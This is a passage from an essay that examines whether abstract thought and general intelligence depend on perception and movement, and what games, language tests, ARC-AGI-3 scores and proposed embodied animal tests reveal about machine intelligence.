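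Abstract thought very probably did evolve from perception and movement, but the reason makes this a poor guide to building machines. Cisek points out that every evolutionary change has to work in an existing animal without disrupting its development, so most sensible designs are never tried. Abstract thought would have evolved from sensorimotor circuits even if they were poorly suited to it, because there was little else it could evolve from, whereas an engineer can start with something else.

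### Maps of things that are not places

If individual dependence is true, people should still use old sensorimotor circuits when they think about abstract matters. Researchers have focused most on the circuits for navigation. When a rat crosses a floor, each "place cell" in its hippocampus fires at one spot. Each "grid cell" in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex fires at many spots, which form a regular pattern of triangles. Together these cells track the animal's location.

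Some cells that mark locations when a rat explores a room also respond to things other than places. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which rats pressed a lever to start a tone of changing pitch and let go when the tone reached a target pitch. Some of these cells fired at particular pitches.

Researchers can rarely record single cells in people, so they look for an indirect sign of grid cells in brain scans. A triangular grid has axes 60 degrees apart, so if someone moves in every direction in turn, activity should rise and fall six times in a full circle, peaking when the movement follows an axis.

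Nitsch, Garvert and colleagues (2024), in *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making*, looked for this pattern in a task without any movement. In the scanner, 46 people watched the values of two options change over three to five steps, then chose the one that would be worth more at the next step. Suppose option A goes from 20 to 30 to 40 while option B goes from 60 to 55 to 50. A is still behind, but the next values will be 50 and 45, so A is the right choice. With A's value on one axis and B's on the other, each trial is a straight line. These lines ran in 36 directions, 10 degrees apart.

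The researchers estimated the orientation of each person's grid from three of the four scanning sessions and tested the estimate on the remaining session. Activity in the entorhinal cortex was higher when a trial's line followed one of the predicted axes. The six-fold pattern was statistically significant, while patterns with four, five, seven or eight peaks were not. People chose correctly 88 percent of the time, and none reported imagining a two-dimensional space.

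This is good evidence that a system for physical space can also represent a pair of changing values. It is weaker evidence that people need that system for the task, because those with a stronger grid signal did not make better choices (correlation −0.08). To show that people need it, researchers would have to disrupt the signal and see whether people's choices got worse.

The location of the signal also varies between studies. Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, scanned 18 people who watched facial expressions change or read pairs of phrases. The emotions varied along two dimensions, pleasantness and intensity. A six-fold pattern appeared in part of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, but not in the entorhinal cortex. Nitsch and colleagues had found the reverse. Ma and Kragel note that their scanner picked up a weaker signal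 from the entorhinal cortex, which may have hidden an effect there. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* did not find the pattern when people heard one vowel turn into another. Even where the pattern appears, its cause is uncertain. The simulations in *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations* suggest that it comes from cells that respond to the direction of movement and happen to line up with the grid.

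These tasks are also very different from mathematics. Pitch, value and pleasantness vary smoothly, so they fit naturally on a line or a plane, but a proof that there are infinitely many primes has no obvious axes. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that mathematical reasoning, too, rests on models that people acquire by acting in the world, but the grid-cell experiments do not test this.

Abstract thought does not depend on vision. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one, and in 1711 he took the chair of mathematics at Cambridge that Isaac Newton had once held. But he could still touch, hear and move, and nobody has ever grown up without any perception or movement. A person's abstract thought may well depend on perception and movement in the broad sense that a child needs some contact with the world to learn anything.

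### Whether any mind needs a body

The participants in the 2025 NeuroAI workshop extend the claim to machines and hypothesize that general intelligence needs a body. In support, Fellous and colleagues argue that all the agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with human behaviour. They add that many animals are clearly intelligent if intelligence means adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing world.

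The evidence from animals doesn't show that general intelligence requires a body. These animals all eat, too, but that doesn't show that general intelligence requires food. All known examples come from one family tree, in which bodies came before intelligence, so they can't show whether intelligence could develop without a body. Defining intelligence by survival and reproduction already assumes a body, because only organisms do both.

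Fellous and colleagues also suggest that a body may be what turns "simulated" general intelligence, which they think language models may already show, into "actual" general intelligence. That distinction needs a test, because without one a supporter could dismiss anything a bodiless machine achieved as simulation, and no result could count against the hypothesis.

In a later paper from the same workshop, dated April 2026, Zador, Fellous and colleagues make a more concrete argument about meaning. They point out that a child has spent months picking things up before learning the word "heavy", while a language model is trained only on how the word is used in text. This argument is persuasive for "heavy" but less so for "prime number", because numbers are not physical objects.

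Pezzulo and colleagues develop the same idea with a more exact notion of a world model. Theirs consists of the hidden state of the surroundings, such as where a cup is and how fragile it is, and a rule for how that state changes when the agent acts. They argue that people form such models first and attach language to them afterwards. A child knows what happens to a dropped cup before learning to call it fragile. AI developers mostly work in the opposite order, training a network on text and then attaching images and actions to what it has learned.

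It is unclear whether the order matters for a machine. Pezzulo and colleagues write that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution. They also accept that learning from recorded data and learning by acting may lead to similar representations of some subjects, including space. Their paper strongly supports the claim that people build language on experience, but leaves open whether every system capable of abstract thought must do the same.

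### Two proofs of 2026

Language models are a direct test of whether all abstract thought depends on perception and movement, because they learned language and mathematics without an animal's body. Two results from the autumn of 2026 rule out the objection, plausible a few years ago, that they only repeated mathematics people had already done.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning the equations would give an infinite speed after a finite time. On September 8, as Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had found such a blow-up in three dimensions. The proof covers a fluid on which a smooth outside force acts.

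According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company heard rumours on September 1 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and it set its agents to work on all the open ones. They had the Navier–Stokes answer about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

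The invariant subspace problem is more abstract. When a globe turns about its axis, every point on the axis stays on the axis, and every point on the flat disc inside the equator stays on that disc. The line through the poles and the plane of the equator are the rotation's two invariant subspaces. The problem is whether every operation of a certain well-behaved kind on a space with infinitely many dimensions has at least one such subspace, other than the point at the centre and the whole space. On December 2 Anthropic released a proof by an internal version of its model Claude that the answer is no. Claude constructed an operation that has no such subspace, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

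Outsiders have since checked the result. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch, and the proof passed three separate checking programs. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, in which lengths and angles behave as they do in ordinary geometry. The distinction matters because mathematicians already knew of counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces.

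If research mathematics counts as abstract thought, these proofs refute the plain form of universal dependence. A defender could answer that the agents did have a body of sorts, since an agent that submits a proof to a checker and reads the error messages is in a feedback loop with its surroundings. But if a proof checker counts as a body, engineers can supply one without building anything like a mouse, and universal dependence no longer supports the building claim. It would not help the defender much if the developers had included images in the training data, because looking at pictures that someone else has taken is not the loop of sensing and moving that Zador and colleagues want AI to master.

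The proofs do not refute the hypothesis of Fellous and colleagues, which is about general intelligence, because a system could excel at mathematics and still lack much of what general intelligence includes. But the proofs do count against the claim that abstract thought must be built on sensorimotor abilities, since in mathematics it evidently doesn't have to be.

### The reply that the models borrow from people

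The best answer for defenders of the building claim is that the models relied on bodies indirectly, by learning from people who have them. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, says that imitating human speech does not give a system a model of the world. "You're mimicking things that have a model of the world: people," he says. On this view, a language model can predict what a person would say about a falling cup, but not what the cup will do.

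The history of mathematics strengthens the reply. People worked out geometry by measuring land and drawing figures, and they wrote the fluid equations after watching and measuring fluids. Even the terms in the December proof, such as "space" and "subspace", come from the world people move around in. A network that trains on mathematical text receives these concepts ready-made, along with centuries of evidence about which ones are useful, so its success doesn't show that the concepts could have been developed without perception and movement.

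Recent methods came from people too. Scientific American traces an approach to blow-up in fluid equations to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge took it up, and in August 2026 they proved, with help from language models, that the Euler equations, which leave out friction, can blow up. Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about this work. OpenAI denies having seen it, but in either case the models were building on earlier work by people.

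However, Sutton doesn't fully apply the objection to mathematics. When Patel brought up the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that "the math problems are different". The consequences of mathematical assumptions can be computed, while those of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience. A model looking for a proof also has a real goal and can find out whether it has reached it, which Sutton thinks is missing when a model merely predicts text. The distinction is reasonable, but it concedes a lot, because if mathematics needs no experience of the world, it is an example of abstract thought that doesn't depend on perception and movement.

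### What networks learn from moves and place names

Sutton's objection also assumes that a network can imitate people well without forming a model of what they are talking about. Researchers have tested this by looking inside networks. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It never saw a board or the rules, yet nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to match a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position, which showed that it had built an internal model of the board and was using it to predict moves.

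Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar for geography in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave the names of cities and landmarks to Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, and could estimate each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. This is weaker evidence than the Othello result, because a network can contain information without using it.

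A third experiment shows how such models can go wrong. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained networks on the turn-by-turn routes of New York taxis. The networks almost always gave valid directions. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from those directions contained streets that do not exist and would be physically impossible. The networks also did much worse when they had to take detours, which a driver with an accurate mental map could handle.

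The Othello network has a world model by Pezzulo and colleagues' definition, since it keeps track of a hidden state and of how each move changes it. Sutton's general claim that imitation builds no model is therefore wrong. He could still be right about models trained on text, because a list of Othello moves records everything that happens on the board, while text leaves out most of what happens when a hand closes on a wet plate. Fellous and colleagues admit that there is no agreed way to tell whether a system has a robust model of the world, so the dispute about language models in general will probably continue.

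### Whether borrowing saves the building claim

If Sutton is right that everything language models know about the world is second-hand, that would support a modest kind of universal dependence, in which every abstract thinker depends in some way on a creature that perceived and moved. It would not support the building claim, which is about what engineers should build first. If a machine can borrow what people learned through their bodies, engineers can work on reasoning without first reproducing that learning. They can build a machine with a mathematician's abilities before one with a mouse's, and in 2026 they did.

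The claim that abstract thought is built on perception and movement would still gain support if models could get only so far with concepts borrowed from people. Perhaps models can answer questions that people have already framed but will stall when a field needs a new concept that only fresh experience could suggest. The proofs of 2026 do not settle whether such a limit exists, because people posed both problems and defined their terms. They do show that any such limit still allows models to solve some problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

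Sutton has another argument for starting with experience, which doesn't require abstract thought to depend on the body. He told Patel that AI researchers could always have started with human knowledge and then switched to methods that learn from experience. In practice, they became attached to the human knowledge, and others who had relied on experience and computing power overtook them. This argument implies that starting with human knowledge could work but probably won't. Mathematics now looks like an exception, since systems that began by imitating human text have produced its most striking machine proofs.

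Even if perception and movement come last, Zador and colleagues may still be right that they make up most of the work in developing general AI. The building claim would then be right about where most of the effort goes, even though it was wrong about where to start. Roboticists are already trying the reversed order by building robot controllers on top of language models, and their progress will show how much work was left after the language models were built.

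## What games and language leave unmeasured

The proofs of 2026 weaken the building claim more than the testing claim, which holds that shared animal abilities are a better measure of how general a machine's intelligence is than games or language. Someone can accept all of the proofs and still doubt that they reveal much about what else the machine can do. This doubt is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale, for example, measures weight accurately but has poor construct validity as a test of fitness.

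### Why an exam can work for people and not for machines

A university entrance exam leaves out most of the abilities a student will need, such as recognising friends, pouring a glass of water or finding the way home. Nearly all applicants have most of these abilities, and those who lack one have usually found other ways to manage. The exam covers writing and calculation because applicants differ much more in how well they do them.

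An example with invented numbers shows what happens when a machine takes the same exam. Suppose overall ability is the average of two scores out of 100, one for written work and one for everyday perception, movement and navigation.

| Candidate | Written exam | Everyday abilities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85 | 97 | 91 |
| Ben | 60 | 98 | 79 |
| Chloe | 40 | 96 | 68 |
| Machine | 95 | 5 | 50 |

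The exam ranks the three people in the same order as the average does, because their everyday scores differ by two points at most. Examiners can safely assume an everyday score of about 97 for people without measuring it, and they do so without noticing. They have no basis for assuming any everyday score for a machine, and the one here comes first in the exam but last overall.

The example assumes that both columns count equally. Someone who thinks pouring water has nothing to do with general intelligence would ignore the second column and rank the machine first. So the argument shows only that an exam gives no information about a machine's everyday abilities. How much those abilities should count depends on what "general" means.

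The same reasoning applies to tests based on animals. No mouse can do algebra, so even if a maze ranks mice perfectly, a robot mouse's score on it is no evidence of whether the robot can. Supporters of the testing claim who use this argument against exams have to accept it against mazes too.

An examiner also assumes that an applicant's answers to twenty questions indicate how they would do on thousands of others. That is reasonable for a person, who can't have memorised every question ever set. But a language model may have trained on the exam's questions, or on so many similar ones that the difference hardly matters.

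### What a game supplies that the world does not

Games have a further weakness as tests, because they remove several of the difficulties that animals face all day.

| In a board or video game | Outside it |
|---|---|
| The rules stay fixed | Conditions change without notice, as when a floor is wet |
| A score or a winner shows how well the player did | Often nothing shows whether a decision was good |
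| Players can start again at no cost | A dropped plate stays broken |
| A computer can simulate the game perfectly | Simulated cloth and water only approximate the real thing |

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero took advantage of all four in 2017, when it played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to match that. Superhuman play after that much practice is impressive, but it doesn't show how the program would cope with a task it could attempt only twice.

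Researchers showed how narrow such skill could be by changing the games slightly. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a standard game-playing network on *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. When they moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network averaged 0.6 points a game. Their own program, which learned rules about how objects affect one another, averaged about 41. The researchers helped it by telling it which pixels belonged to which objects.

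In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) made Atari games easier. People coped well with the simpler versions, but the networks' scores fell sharply. In *Pong*, for instance, a network can learn to track the opponent's paddle rather than the ball, because the two usually move together. It then plays badly against an opponent that stands still, even though such an opponent is easier to beat.

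Training a network on many versions of a game partly prepares it for new ones, but only with more practice than any animal gets. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) generated thousands of levels of a simple platform game. Networks trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and a smaller gap remained even after 16,000.

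*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. That program did not play Go well in general, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, a danger KataGo failed to detect until it was too late. People could also learn the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

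A year later, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): a version of KataGo trained on positions of this kind, another trained over several rounds against new attackers, and a third with a different type of network. All three resisted the old attack better, but newly trained attackers won 91, 81 and 78 percent of their games against them, respectively, mostly with variations on the same attack.

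The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because no Go professional has faced an opponent that could practise millions of times against a frozen copy of their brain. Such an opponent might find absurd weaknesses in people too. But a professional who lost two games to the same trick would watch for it in the third, whereas KataGo does not learn from one game to the next unless someone retrains it. Zador and colleagues find that game-playing systems lack this kind of flexible learning.

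All these failures involve networks that had each learned a single game. They don't show how a current language model would handle a game it has never seen, but researchers now have a test for that.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it started with and the experience it has had. If one pupil speaks good French after ten years of lessons and another speaks it almost as well after six months, the second is probably the better learner, although the first would score higher on a French test.

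Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consisted of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker saw a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and had to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A second, harder version followed in 2025. Developers can still give their models heavy practice on these puzzles by generating millions of similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a sign of such practice. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning contained the correct code for the colours, even though the instructions hadn't included it.

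The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys and sometimes click squares. There are no instructions and no stated goal. The player has to find out what the keys do, guess what counts as winning, and then win a series of increasingly difficult levels. The designers used no words, numbers or familiar pictures. They assumed only a basic grasp of objects, shapes, simple physics and the idea that some things pursue goals.

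The score depends on how many actions the machine takes compared with people who are also new to the game. For each level, the number of actions a person needed is divided by the number the machine needed, and the result is squared. A machine that needs 20 actions where a person needed 10 gets 25 percent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, since a player may get through the first by luck.

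The foundation describes the games as 100 percent solvable by humans. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of the ten completed. This means that some people can solve each game, but a typical person might well fail some of them.

Machines' scores rose from almost zero to perfect in about eight months. In the table, the March scores come from the foundation's paper, the July score from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score in November.

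| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The last two columns differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and determines what it can remember. The standard harness lets a model carry notes from one move to the next, and the other also preserves the reasoning behind its earlier moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company looked into this because GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these puzzles, even though it had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon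 game. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, seems to give the software too much credit for the 99.9 percent. ARC Prize says this harness preserves the model's earlier thinking and shortens long conversations, and it wouldn't be cheating for a human player to remember their earlier thinking. Other harnesses add human ideas about how to play. Zeng and colleagues built one that has models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. It reached about 99 percent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. ARC Prize had warned in March that such help can carry over poorly from one game to another. With one specially designed harness, Claude Opus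 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and stayed at 0 on another.

A system can also do well on modest hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that used an open-source language model, ran offline on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. It tested its guesses about the rules a few actions at a time and recorded which had passed and which had failed. Nobody had trained it on the test games. GPT-6 Astra also turned what it saw into logical rules, and it invented its own shorthand to track them. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

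This is very different from a *Breakout* network that fails when the paddle moves. It also complicates a simple version of the testing claim, which contrasts games with shared animal abilities, because ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that tests one of those abilities, flexible learning.

### How much these scores measure

The ARC-AGI-3 score covers only part of what Chollet wanted to measure. It counts actions within a game and ignores how much the model practised beforehand on other games, how long it thinks, and what the thinking costs. OpenAI's best run in September cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or some $340 for a game that most people finish in a few minutes. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) suspect in *DiG-bench* that developers now train models on so many simulated tasks that many short games are in-between versions of tasks the models have already seen. If so, the scores partly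 reflect skill from earlier training, which Chollet wanted to exclude.

The very low scores in March may instead have understated the models' ability. Battleday and colleagues object that the games test vision as well as the discovery of rules. They rewrote five of the public games as text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level in about as many steps as people took. The same model had scored 0.4 percent on the official test. The foundation had argued that seeing the grid wasn't the obstacle, because models did well on some games once they had the right strategy. The text experiment doesn't settle this, because the public games are easier and the text set-up also let the model keep its reasoning between moves, so memory may have mattered as much as sight. Either way, 0.4 percent was a poor measure of how well the model could reason about an unknown game.

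Battleday and colleagues built 70 text games with hidden rules, such as lilies that grow only on the graves of roses. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of them. When given the rules in plain language, it won 69. This is good evidence that the difficulty lies in discovering the rules, because a model that couldn't plan or remember would have failed even with the rules. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 5, won 50 games without help. At least one person beat each game on the first attempt, though some players needed more than an hour.

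They also tested Opus 5 with a harness that had scored 95.5 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. On their two hardest groups of games, it did no better than Opus 5 with a basic harness. Success on one set of unfamiliar games therefore doesn't guarantee success on another, though newer models might close that gap as they did with ARC-AGI-3.

A high score in a game that the system has practised is weak evidence of general intelligence. Unfamiliar games are a much better test, at least of flexible learning, but even these leave out most of what an animal does. Their designers made them turn-based so that they would test reasoning rather than perception or reflexes. Unlike a squirrel jumping between branches, the model can choose its move while nothing else is moving, its key presses always register, and many of the games let it undo a mistake.

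### What passing the Turing test showed

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a machine would play the imitation game so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying it after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that a machine did much better than that.

The study's 284 participants were students and paid online workers. Each questioner exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Questioners chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 percent of conversations, Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56 percent, and GPT-4o in 21 percent. They chose ELIZA, a 1966 program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, in 23 percent.

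A perfect imitation would score 50 percent, because questioners would have to guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73 percent, which means questioners found it more convincing than the actual people. Many of them made small talk or asked about feelings and daily life, and the model was evidently better than the human participants at giving the answers they expected.

GPT-4.5 got its best result when instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that role, its score fell to 36 percent. The model had the same knowledge and capacity to reason in both cases, so the test can't have been measuring mainly those. Jones and Bergen describe it as a test of how humanlike a machine seems rather than a direct test of intelligence. Zador and colleagues had attributed part of language models' success to how easily people credit a conversation partner with intelligence. ELIZA's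 score supports them, since a program with no understanding fooled 23 percent of its questioners.

### Language and reasoning in the brain

Fluent speech is a fair sign of clear thinking among healthy adults, but the two may be less closely connected than they appear. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews the evidence from the brain. When people read or listen to speech, a group of areas becomes active, mostly on the left side of the brain. These areas respond very little when people do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles or read computer code, which mainly engage other areas.

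Studies of patients with brain damage provide stronger evidence than scans, which show which areas are active during a task but not which ones it needs. Some people lose almost all their language after a stroke but can still play chess, do sums and work out what caused an event. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who couldn't tell from a sentence whether a man had killed a lion or the lion had killed the man, but could still do calculations in which the order of the numbers mattered.

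If people can reason without language, a system might have language without much reasoning. In their workshop report, Fellous and colleagues conclude that language is a medium for expressing thought, not thought itself. They ask whether AI systems should keep the two in separate modules, as the brain seems to.

The finding weakens fluency as evidence of reasoning, but it concerns human brains, and a language model may not divide its work in the same way. The finding also doesn't weaken the evidence from a correct answer to a difficult problem. When Claude constructed its counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, the evidence of reasoning was the counterexample itself, which would have been just as good if written in clumsy English.

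### The reply that language reaches almost everything

Conversation is only one use of language, and defenders of language-based tests can concede that it is a weak test. People also use words to teach surgery, draft laws, plan bridges and explain jokes. A test in words can therefore cover nearly every subject, which was one of Turing's reasons for choosing writing, and few other formats can cover as many.

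The defenders can also point out that scores on very different tests tend to rise together. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score is

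1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. If a is 1, a model two points above the difficulty should score 88 percent, and a model two points below it should score 12 percent. These few numbers fit the results of many models on many tests fairly well.

The index is built on the assumption that one number can describe a model, so it can't by itself prove that assumption. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) examined the question more directly in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They found that a single underlying factor accounted for about 80 percent of the variation among models on a set of standard tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other subjects.

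This is real evidence of generality, but a shared factor can appear even when no single ability underlies the scores. Among schoolchildren aged five to eighteen, shoe size correlates with spelling because older children have bigger feet and spell better. Similarly, newer and larger models get more data and more training of every kind, and their developers work on many tests at once. The factor also reflects only the tests included in the analysis, nearly all of which take place on a computer, though some include images. In the invented example, adding ten written exams would make the first column more reliable but leave the second one empty.

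Long practical work is better evidence than any exam. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks that mostly involved software, then estimated how long a task could be before AI models failed half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By late 2026 the leading models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. During such a job, files go missing, programs crash for unrelated reasons and the first plan turns out to be wrong. A system that finishes must adapt to problems the instructions didn't mention, which is much of what Zador and colleagues mean by flexibility.

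The testing claim's case against language is therefore partly weaker. Days of varied work through text show a good deal about general intelligence, probably more than a mouse's maze would, even though a pleasant conversation shows little. The claim is still right that none of this work requires a machine to see a cluttered room, cross it and pick something up. Mouse tests can fill that gap, but as an addition to language tests rather than a better substitute.

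### Whether critics are moving the goalposts

Many people who work on AI are tired of this discussion. Critics said that machines couldn't play chess, then that they couldn't play Go, hold a conversation or prove a new theorem. Each time a machine succeeded, the critics decided that the task had never required intelligence. A quip usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. On this view, critics who now point to folding laundry are repeating the same pattern.

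Some changes of mind were reasonable. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but could do nothing else. People then had good reason to stop regarding chess as a test of general intelligence, because a program without it had beaten the best human player.

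The foundation behind the ARC tests calls the gap between AI and human-level general intelligence "a moving target" by definition, and it has always said that each version measures only what is still missing. According to Faisal, it plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will test whether machines can invent new ideas. Because the designers replace each version once machines master it, the series can't show that machines are far from general intelligence, only that the designers can still find something machines do badly.

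A fair way to judge the charge that critics change their demands once machines meet them is to check when a critic raised an objection and whether the reason for it still holds. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could pass the Turing test by looking up stored replies, more than forty years before any machine passed. Moravec and Brooks pointed to perception and movement in the 1980s, years before a computer beat the world chess champion or passed for a person in conversation. Zador and colleagues submitted their article before ChatGPT came out. The demand for animal abilities has not changed in about forty years, so the charge mostly doesn't apply to it.

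The charge of moving the goalposts is stronger against the supporting arguments. The claim that language models lack physical common sense was a prediction, and Zador admitted that the prediction was wrong when GPT-4 explained the problem with using spaghetti as shoelaces. The charge applies to anyone who instead asks for a deeper kind of common sense without saying how to recognise it.

Supporters of the embodied Turing test could run into the same trouble. If a robot mouse passes every test, some of them will probably object that it is only a bundle of separate programs. The objection may well be correct, but it will be much more convincing if they say beforehand how they would identify such a bundle.

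## Tests that compare machines with animals

Defenders of the testing claim need to name a test that researchers can run. The embodied Turing test is still mostly a plan, though a fairly detailed one, but several groups have tested machines on simulated versions of experiments that psychologists designed for rats, crows and apes.

### The embodied Turing test as a procedure

Every species has its own abilities, so Zador and colleagues propose a separate test for each. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. For any one species, the plan comes down to five steps:

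1. Choose a species that neuroscientists already know well.
2. Record what the living animals do, with cameras that track their limbs in three dimensions.
3. Build the animal's body in a physics simulator, including its skeleton, muscles and tendons.
4. Train a controller, the program that moves the body in response to what it senses. Recordings from the animal's brain can guide the design.
5. Compare the artificial animal's behaviour with that of the living one.

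The artificial animal could also be a robot, but a simulation lets researchers run far more trials. Laboratories have built simulated rats and flies in roughly this way, but Zador and colleagues judged in 2023 that no system was close to passing.

One proposal is to test machines against a ladder of species, from worms and flies through fish and rodents to primates. The ladder starts with moving towards food and away from threats, which almost all animals do. More advanced skills include combining smell with sight, returning to a remembered place, weighing food against danger and handling objects precisely. Even worms have most of these skills to some extent, so species higher on the ladder differ mostly in doing them better and combining them in new ways.

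The ladder could also test the building claim. If engineers can turn a successful artificial fish into an artificial rat with a little extra work, that would support the hope that they can easily adapt an AI system from one species to another. If they have to start again for each species, that would count against this hope. The order of the species is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, because living species are not stages on the way to one another. Flies have been evolving for as long as monkeys have, and flying may be harder to reproduce than a fish's swimming.

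### What "indistinguishable" means

The 2023 article gives two standards for artificial animals. In its abstract, they have to reach "skill levels akin to their living counterparts". Elsewhere, their behaviour has to be indistinguishable from the living animal's. A robot squirrel that never missed a branch would meet the first standard but fail the second, because real squirrels sometimes fall.

The judge in Turing's game could be anyone, because everyone has years of practice at conversation, but few people know beavers that well. Someone watching a short video might accept a crude imitation, while a zoologist would notice that the animal never stopped to sniff. Software trained to tell real recordings from simulated ones might even reject an excellent artificial beaver because of a slight tremor in its tail. The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the judge, and Zador and colleagues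 specify neither a judge nor a pass mark.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, offer a statistical definition instead. No two mice behave exactly alike, so an artificial mouse shouldn't have to resemble a real one more closely than other mice do. Researchers choose a measure M of how much two animals differ, based for example on how fast they run and how often they pause. They then collect two sets of distances:

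- between animals: M(animal i, animal j) for every pair of animals
- from the model: M(model, animal i) for every animal

The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

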